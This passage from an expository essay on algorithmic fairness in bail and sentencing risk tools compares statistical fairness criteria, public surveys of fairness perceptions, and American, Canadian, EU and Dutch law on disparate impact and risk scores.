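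Another objection is that a decision rule is the wrong place to repair injustice. Hedden draws an analogy with congestion pricing, a charge for driving in the city at busy times, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A government could exempt poor drivers, but that would allow more traffic. Hedden argues that it would do better to charge everyone and cut income tax for people with low earnings. Likewise, a state should predict risk accurately and address inequality through reparations, criminal justice reform or taxes.

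This is convincing for a legislature but less so for a judge, who cannot change the tax code. Hedden accepts that the better policy may be politically impossible, and that the harm done by using a fair predictor is sometimes a good reason to modify or abandon it. His possible remedies outside the predictor include different risk thresholds for different groups. He mentions that the law professor Aziz Huq has suggested this for Black and white defendants, but only for less serious, non-violent crimes. Since a court would achieve parity by using different thresholds, Hedden's position allows parity as a policy, though not as a requirement of fairness for the score itself.

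Some writers want reforms that go much further than equalizing rates. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, proposes that officials first identify the inequality and the reforms that might remedy it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. Jenny Davis and her co-authors propose "algorithmic reparation", under which a hiring tool would give women higher scores because past discrimination left them underrepresented in its data. Such corrections are easier to justify in hiring than in bail. An employer who hires a woman because of a corrected score usually gets a competent employee, whereas a court that lowers a violent defendant's score to correct for past injustice puts other people in danger.

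Sandra Mayson's proposal fits detention better. She argues that officials should not confuse risk with blame, and should respond to high risk with support where they can. If a high-risk flag led to housing or drug treatment, false positive rates would still be unequal, but the people wrongly flagged would get help they did not need instead of time in jail. This works only for defendants whom a court can safely release under supervision, so the choice of fairness standard would still matter for the rest.

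### Attempts to reconcile the standards

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, suggests comparing people who are alike except for their group. In the invented court, matching defendants from groups A and B who are in the same risk band gives 750 pairs, with 125 in the high band, 125 in the medium band and 500 in the low band. Under the single threshold, the matched defendants from each group have a false positive rate of 4.5%, a false negative rate of 50% and a predictive value of 80%, so both error rates and predictive values are equal across the groups.

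The conflict disappears because matching removes the difference in base rates. It does this by dropping 250 high-band people from group A and 250 medium-band people from group B, who are the reason the groups differ. A defender of the court would be satisfied, but a critic who thinks poverty or policing put those 250 people from group A in the high band would object that the comparison leaves out the people he is worried about.

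Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is partly made up of the facts that correlate with it. If schools and parents steer boys towards mathematics, then studying mathematics is partly what it is to be treated as male, and comparing men and women with the same degree already removes some of the effect of sex. On this view, matching Black and white defendants on arrests or neighbourhood would remove part of what race is. Even without this account of race, Beigang's proposal has the same difficulty as conditional demographic parity, because somebody must decide which differences are legitimate. Beigang also argues in *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) that, in some realistic circumstances, a predictor that would give a person the same result if his group were different must violate both equalized odds and equal predictive values.

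Eva replaces calibration with a standard called base rate tracking, which requires differences between the groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. He argues that it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is in fact riskier. The Stanford entry objects that fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences, as when airports screen everybody's bags although some travellers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

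Base rate tracking is also easy to satisfy. The invented score averages 40% in group A and 30% in group B, so it passes. If a clerk shuffled the scores at random within each group, the averages would stay the same and the score would still pass, though it would no longer give any information about individuals. The standard is therefore at most one requirement among several.

Even this weak requirement, base rate tracking, conflicts with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the two cannot hold together outside trivial cases. The reason is the same as for calibrated scores. Suppose reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too. If the groups' base rates differ, base rate tracking then requires the average for reoffenders to be 1 higher than the average for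 non-reoffenders, which only a perfect predictor achieves.

*Fair equality of chances* derives both equal error rates and equal predictive values from a single principle. People who are equal in whatever justifies treating people differently should have the same expectation of an advantage, regardless of their group. If future behaviour is the justification and the decision is the advantage, the principle requires equal error rates. If the decision is the justification and the outcome is the advantage, it requires equal predictive values. The two requirements still conflict, but the principle shows that the choice between them depends on what counts as the justification and what counts as the advantage. A bail court, for example, has to decide whether a defendant deserves release because he would not reoffend or because the evidence against him is too weak. Courts can act only on the evidence,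 which favours the second answer. But the evidence may be worse for some groups, and then the first answer explains what has gone wrong.

### Weighing the consequences directly

A consequentialist would not impose any of these standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend listing the costs and benefits of each decision and choosing the policy with the best total. For a university that wants both well-prepared and diverse students, they prove that common fairness requirements almost always lead to policies that everyone with those two aims would reject in favor of another available policy.

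A court could count inequality as one of the harms it weighs. In the invented court, each time a high-band detainee from group A is released and a medium-band defendant from group B is detained instead, the swap allows 0.4 more crimes on average and narrows the gap in detention rates by 0.2 percentage points. Closing the gap therefore allows two more crimes per point. Someone who would accept three more crimes to narrow the gap by a point should choose parity, and someone who would accept only one should keep the single threshold. With a continuous score, the first swaps allow almost no additional crime, so most people who care at all about the gap would close part of it, which neither demographic parity nor a single threshold does.

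People disagree about the weights, but that is a weak reason to prefer parity or a single threshold, because a court that adopts either rule also chooses weights without stating them. A more serious objection is that adding up costs lets a large benefit to the public outweigh the harm to a harmless person in jail. Bernard Harcourt rejects all prediction in criminal justice, whichever of these standards it meets, because he thinks punishment should depend on what someone has done. Pretrial detention is not officially a punishment, but a defendant who is detained for 112 days may experience it as one.

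Consequentialists also disagree about whose welfare to compare. Huq would count the harms and benefits to a racial minority as a whole, including the crimes its members avoid suffering. Hellman thinks that only the people whom the algorithm scores should be compared. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of the decision-maker, since they treat a bank as unbiased when it maximises profit. He would study how decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. For court decisions, this means finding out what happens to victims and to defendants' jobs and families, which requires far more data than comparing error rates does.

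Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the statistical properties of algorithms are more than loosely connected to what happens to people. The Wisconsin trial partly supports him, because showing the judge a score hardly changed the decisions. But error rates still matter where a court follows a score closely, because a wrongly flagged defendant goes to jail as a result.

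### What people say they prefer

Surveys can show whether the public sees a standard as fair, though not whether it is morally right. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause recruited people online and repeatedly asked them which of two algorithms discriminated more when predicting reoffending or skin cancer. Participants saw each algorithm's predictions for a small set of people alongside the true outcomes. The researchers chose each new pair of algorithms to narrow down which definition of fairness best matched a participant's answers. Demographic parity matched most people's answers best in both settings, even when the researchers explained the alternatives.

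In 2020, Galen Harrison, Blase Ur and their colleagues asked 502 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare two imperfect models for deciding whether to grant bail. Each model equalised a property between racial groups that the other let differ. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes and whether the model considered race. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and a sizeable minority strongly preferred the opposite in every comparison. Participants also did not agree that a model was better than a human judge, even when most of them considered it fair.

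The preference for equality seems to weaken when people learn that groups differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, described a system that predicts cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7. One was 88% accurate for both races, another was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

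When the question gave no separate accuracies, participants rated the system with the higher equal accuracy as the fairest. When the separate accuracies were equal, they preferred either equal system to the unequal one. But when the separate accuracies differed, the system that preserved the difference got the highest average rating, clearly ahead of the 83% system and less clearly ahead of the 88% one. This is strange because the 88% system is better for Race B than the system that preserved the difference, and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original accuracies as a reference point. Some may also have found it implausible that a system could do so well for Race B.

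Participants were more hesitant about the unequal system when the race with better results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data. That system still had the highest average rating, but its lead could have been due to chance. This suggests that people accept a gap more readily if they think one group is harder to predict than if they think somebody collected too little data about it. Lazar and Stone draw a similar distinction.

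The study is small and its sample is unusual. Of 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and checks for careless answers left 85. The researchers recruited them through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists, and their average age was 30. The same 85 people rated every system, but the researchers used a statistical test designed for separate groups to compare the ratings. Tong and colleagues conclude that standards such as equal error rates may conflict with how people judge fairness, but participants saw only overall accuracy, not false positives or false negatives.

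Of the three studies, this one is the furthest from detention, because a defendant who will reoffend has a reason to want a less accurate court, while a patient in Race B has no such reason to want a less accurate test. The bail survey by Harrison and colleagues is more relevant, though its participants were choosing for strangers. Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and other work in which past experience of bias affected people's judgements of fairness. Defendants, victims and people from heavily policed neighbourhoods might therefore answer differently from online workers.

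A more useful survey for a court would describe the rules by their results. For example, one rule might jail 100 harmless people and miss 300 reoffenders, while another jails 150 and misses 350 but detains both groups equally often. The survey would also tell participants why the groups' recorded rates differ, or that nobody knows, since the study by Tong and colleagues suggests that people's answers depend heavily on what they believe about the cause.

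## What the law requires

American law does not mention demographic parity or equal error rates. Judges and legislators instead use two ideas of discrimination, developed mostly in employment cases. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that ignores group membership but falls more heavily on one group without enough justification. The invented court's single threshold involves no disparate treatment, since the court never looks at anyone's group. But the threshold falls more heavily on group A, whose members the court detains three times as often.

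Of the two doctrines, disparate impact is closer to demographic parity, because a plaintiff begins by comparing groups' selection rates. The ban on disparate treatment is closest to using a single threshold for everyone, because both require officials to ignore group membership. Neither doctrine has an equivalent of equal error rates. A gap in false positive rates might persuade a judge to look more closely at a risk tool, but no federal statute makes such a gap unlawful in itself.

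### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Until 1965, Duke Power, a North Carolina company, confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. It then required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees hired before the requirement did the same jobs well without a diploma, so the company could not show that the diploma measured ability to do the work. The Court held the requirements unlawful regardless of the company's intent. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on discrimination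 at work.

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies set a numerical test for adverse impact in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which fails the test. Hiring 48 women would raise the ratio to 0.80, the minimum that passes.

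The guidelines count people who get the job, so the matching figure for a court is the share of people it releases.

| Rule in the invented court | Released, A and B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 62.5% and 87.5% | 0.71 |
| Equal false positive rates | 70% and 80% | 0.88 |
| Equalized odds | 73.3% and 76.7% | 0.96 |
| Demographic parity | 75% and 75% | 1.00 |

The four-fifths rule is much looser than parity. With 500 jail places, the court could reach a release-rate ratio of 0.80 by detaining about 333 people from group A and 167 from group B, a third of the way from the single threshold to parity. It would release about 17 more reoffenders than under the single threshold, compared with 50 more under parity. New York's bail judges would pass with a ratio of 0.91, even though they detained Black defendants 1.3 times as often as white defendants.

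The rule is only a starting point. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. An employer who hires three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, but one different decision would reverse the result. An employer can also defend a test by validating it, for example by showing that scores correlate with job performance. If two tests are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact under the guidelines. This is the legal counterpart of choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models. Emily Black and her co-authors, on whose work Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely, argue that companies should be required to search for such models.

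Validation tests whether scores predict performance, which is closer to calibration than to equal error rates. Under another part of the guidelines, a test is unfair if one group scores lower without a matching gap in performance. Philosophers now call a similar idea base rate tracking. So an accurate predictor with unequal selection rates can be lawful even in employment, where disparate impact law is strongest.

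### Why unequal impact rarely changes a criminal case

Title VII governs employers, so a defendant who objects to his detention usually has to rely on the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the District of Columbia police failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate impact does not by itself violate the guarantee of equal protection. A challenger has to prove that officials meant to discriminate.

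The Court applied this to sentencing in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for 39 facts other than race, the researchers found that defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims. This comparison tests conditional demographic parity by the victim's race. The majority assumed the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because it did not show that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. They also worried that accepting his argument would open every other kind of sentence to the same challenge.

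An equal protection claim requires proof of discriminatory purpose, so a COMPAS score is not unconstitutional merely because it fails the four-fifths rule. Such a purpose is hard to prove because few people write it down, and a risk tool that does not consider race leaves a challenger with even less evidence.

Some states go further. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets a defendant use statistics to show that prosecutors or courts in a county have treated people of his race more harshly than similarly situated people of other races, without having to prove that anyone intended it. The act comes close to requiring conditional parity.

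### Separate thresholds as disparate treatment

A court that wants equal selection rates or equal false positive rates across races usually needs a separate threshold for each race. Two equally risky defendants can then get different decisions because of their race, which is disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress banned adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. An employer that used Feldman and colleagues' repair method on a hiring test would almost certainly break that rule.

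The two ideas conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters written exams for promotion. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. White firefighters who had done well, and one Hispanic firefighter, sued for disparate treatment and won. The Supreme Court agreed that the ratio was well below four fifths, but held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case. New Haven had no such evidence, because the exams were related to the job.

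The law is stricter still for government bodies. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants because of race is a disadvantage for others. Parity creates the same kind of disadvantage in the invented court, which must jail extra people from group B because of their group.

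Officials who classify people by race must show that they have a compelling reason and that the classification is narrowly tailored to it. The Supreme Court named two reasons it had accepted: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. A county that could prove its own police had unlawfully inflated Black residents' records might have an argument under the first. A general appeal to bad schools or past injustice, the usual moral case for parity, would probably fail.

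### Uses of race or sex that may be lawful

The law still allows auditors to record race, compare selection and error rates, and publish the results without treating any defendant differently. The justices in *Ricci* also accepted that an employer may consider race while designing a test, before anyone has taken it. Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models before using either is similar, and seems the safest legal way to narrow gaps. This approach has some support after 2023. A selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with places for the best students from every middle school, partly to increase diversity. A federal appeals court upheld the plan, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review it.

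The law is less clear on whether a model may use race as an input. Deborah Hellman, who defends comparing error rates, argues that the law allows some such uses. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. A model could use race to count housing only for white defendants, while applying the same threshold to everyone. Hellman thinks this need not be disparate treatment. Her argument fits the evidence that a score can be unfair because it ignores information, but no Supreme Court decision has settled the question.

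A model that added points for being Black would almost certainly be unlawful. *Buck v. Davis* (2017) concerned a Texas death penalty trial at which a psychologist testified that Black men were statistically more likely to be violent. The Supreme Court found the testimony so damaging that it allowed the defendant to reopen his case, even though his own lawyer had called the psychologist.

Courts review classifications by sex less strictly than those by race, but a statistical difference may still not be enough to justify one. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited figures showing that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. The Supreme Court struck the law down because a rule for all young men based on the behaviour of 2% was too crude. The difference in reoffending between women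 and men with the same COMPAS score supports a classification by sex better than Oklahoma's figures did, and it bears directly on the decision.

### Loomis: a warning label

The leading American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, in connection with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk on all its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not examine the secret formula, the score described groups rather than him, and it took his sex into account.

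The court rejected all three arguments. On sex, it accepted that men reoffend more often than women and concluded that a tool that ignored this would be less accurate, so including sex served accuracy rather than a discriminatory purpose. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. Because he had not brought an equal protection claim, the court did not decide whether the use of sex would violate equal protection.

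The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and the court thought it unnecessary to settle this. That was probably a mistake, because the court's reasoning about accuracy holds only if being male adds to the score. If the software instead only ranks men against men and women against women, the riskiest 30% of each sex get the same ranks. This produces demographic parity between the sexes, but it makes a man and a woman with the same rank look equally risky even though he is more likely to reoffend.

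The judges limited how courts may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a judge must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The ruling requires neither equal selection rates nor equal error rates. It addresses the dispute over the false positives ProPublica reported only by having the sentencing judge warned. In the Wisconsin trial of pretrial scores, showing judges the score hardly changed their decisions, which gives some reason to doubt that a paragraph of warnings would change them.

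### Ewert: a duty to check

Canada's Supreme Court required more in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and the service had known of concerns about this since 2000.

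By seven votes to two, the judges held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. It could not keep relying on the tools without investigating whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. But Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including his equality claim, because he had not proved that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

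Wisconsin's court had faced a similar gap in the evidence and required only a disclosure. The Canadian ruling puts the burden on the agency that uses the tool, which has the data and can do the research. Its requirement is closest to calibration, since a tool works for Indigenous prisoners if its scores mean what they are supposed to mean for them. It does not require equal selection rates or equal error rates, so a tool could satisfy *Ewert* and still wrongly flag a larger share of Indigenous prisoners if their recorded reoffending rate were higher.

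### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give enforcing it low priority. According to the order, such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination and pushes employers into racial balancing.

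The first claim is overstated. Employers can validate their tests, and New Haven lost its case because its exams were defensible. The second claim is stronger, because balancing can be easier than validation. The hypothetical court could satisfy the four-fifths rule immediately by swapping 42 people according to their group. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues in *Trump’s Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

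For criminal justice, the most important change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including many police forces and state courts. Since 1966, Justice Department regulations had also barred recipients from using methods that have the effect of discriminating. The Supreme Court weakened these provisions in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which held that private people could not sue to enforce them, leaving enforcement to the government. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed the provisions with effect from 10 December 2025, and will now pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI. The Department of Transportation (2026) made matching changes from 11 June 2026.

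Defendants lose little directly, since they could not have sued under those rules anyway. But the federal government has given up its main way of challenging a local court's unequal detention rates without proving intent to discriminate.

In June 2026, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced an opinion on employment by the office that advises the executive branch on law. It states that employers need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog, quotes passages that presume background checks and aptitude tests are job-related and limit liability to practices with no plausible connection to the job. On that reading, almost any score with some predictive power would meet the standard, however unequal its selection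 rates.

Other agencies have acted on the opinion. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In that guidance, the EEOC had warned employers that arrest records in particular are weak evidence of what someone has done.

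The four-fifths rule was still in the federal code after the June opinion, according to an article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' commentary. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. Withdrawing them would not end disparate-impact liability in employment. The opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Only Congress can repeal the 1991 statute, and judges need not accept the Justice Department's reading of it.

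### Colorado's law and the challenge to it

The 2025 order also directed the Attorney General to look for grounds to override state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. Colorado became the main target. Its 2024 act on artificial intelligence required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact, in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. The list did not include bail or sentencing. The act set no numerical standard. Its focus was closest to selection rates, but it did not require them to be equal.

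The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. In December 2025, a further executive order on state AI laws singled out the act on the ground that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal impact. A rule requiring exact parity would do that, since even a perfect predictor fails parity when base rates differ, but the act's duty of reasonable care does not require exact parity. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act pushed companies towards racial balancing while exempting uses of race meant to increase diversity.

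In May, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system is involved, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review. It therefore requires neither demographic parity nor equal error rates, though Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

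### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or a personality assessment. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines have been possible since August of that year. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban therefore usually won't apply to a tool that relies on a defendant's charges and convictions, but it would apply to one that relied only on age, neighbourhood and attitudes.

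Tools that predict reoffending for police, prosecutors or prisons and fall outside the ban count as high-risk. Their makers will have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, state how accurate the system is, including for the groups it will be used on, and allow for human oversight. The act also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

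None of this requires equal selection rates or equal error rates. Reporting accuracy by group may reveal unequal error rates, but a maker can report a gap without fixing it. The act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their results. A table of points that officials wrote by hand may not be covered, even if it produces the same gaps as a trained model.

### The Dutch assessment framework

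The clearest legal use of demographic parity is in the Netherlands. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for judging whether risk profiles discriminate by race or nationality. It applies demographic parity to profiles used to select people for closer investigation, such as fraud checks. The framework does not explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates, which is Bargh and colleagues' main criticism of it.

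Unequal selection rates do not settle a case by themselves under Dutch equality law, just as a ratio below four fifths did not under the American guidelines. An organisation can justify an indirect distinction if it has a legitimate aim and its method is suitable and necessary. Errors can matter here, because a profile that mostly picks out innocent people is hard to defend as suitable. But an organisation with equal selection rates may never have to justify its method.

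In 2024 the Dutch government apologised to students after investigators found that the education agency had checked the grants of students with a migration background much more often than those of other students, although the profile it used to select students for checks did not include ethnicity. The government later set aside money to compensate them. In the United States, students in the same position would now have to prove intentional discrimination to win under Title VI.
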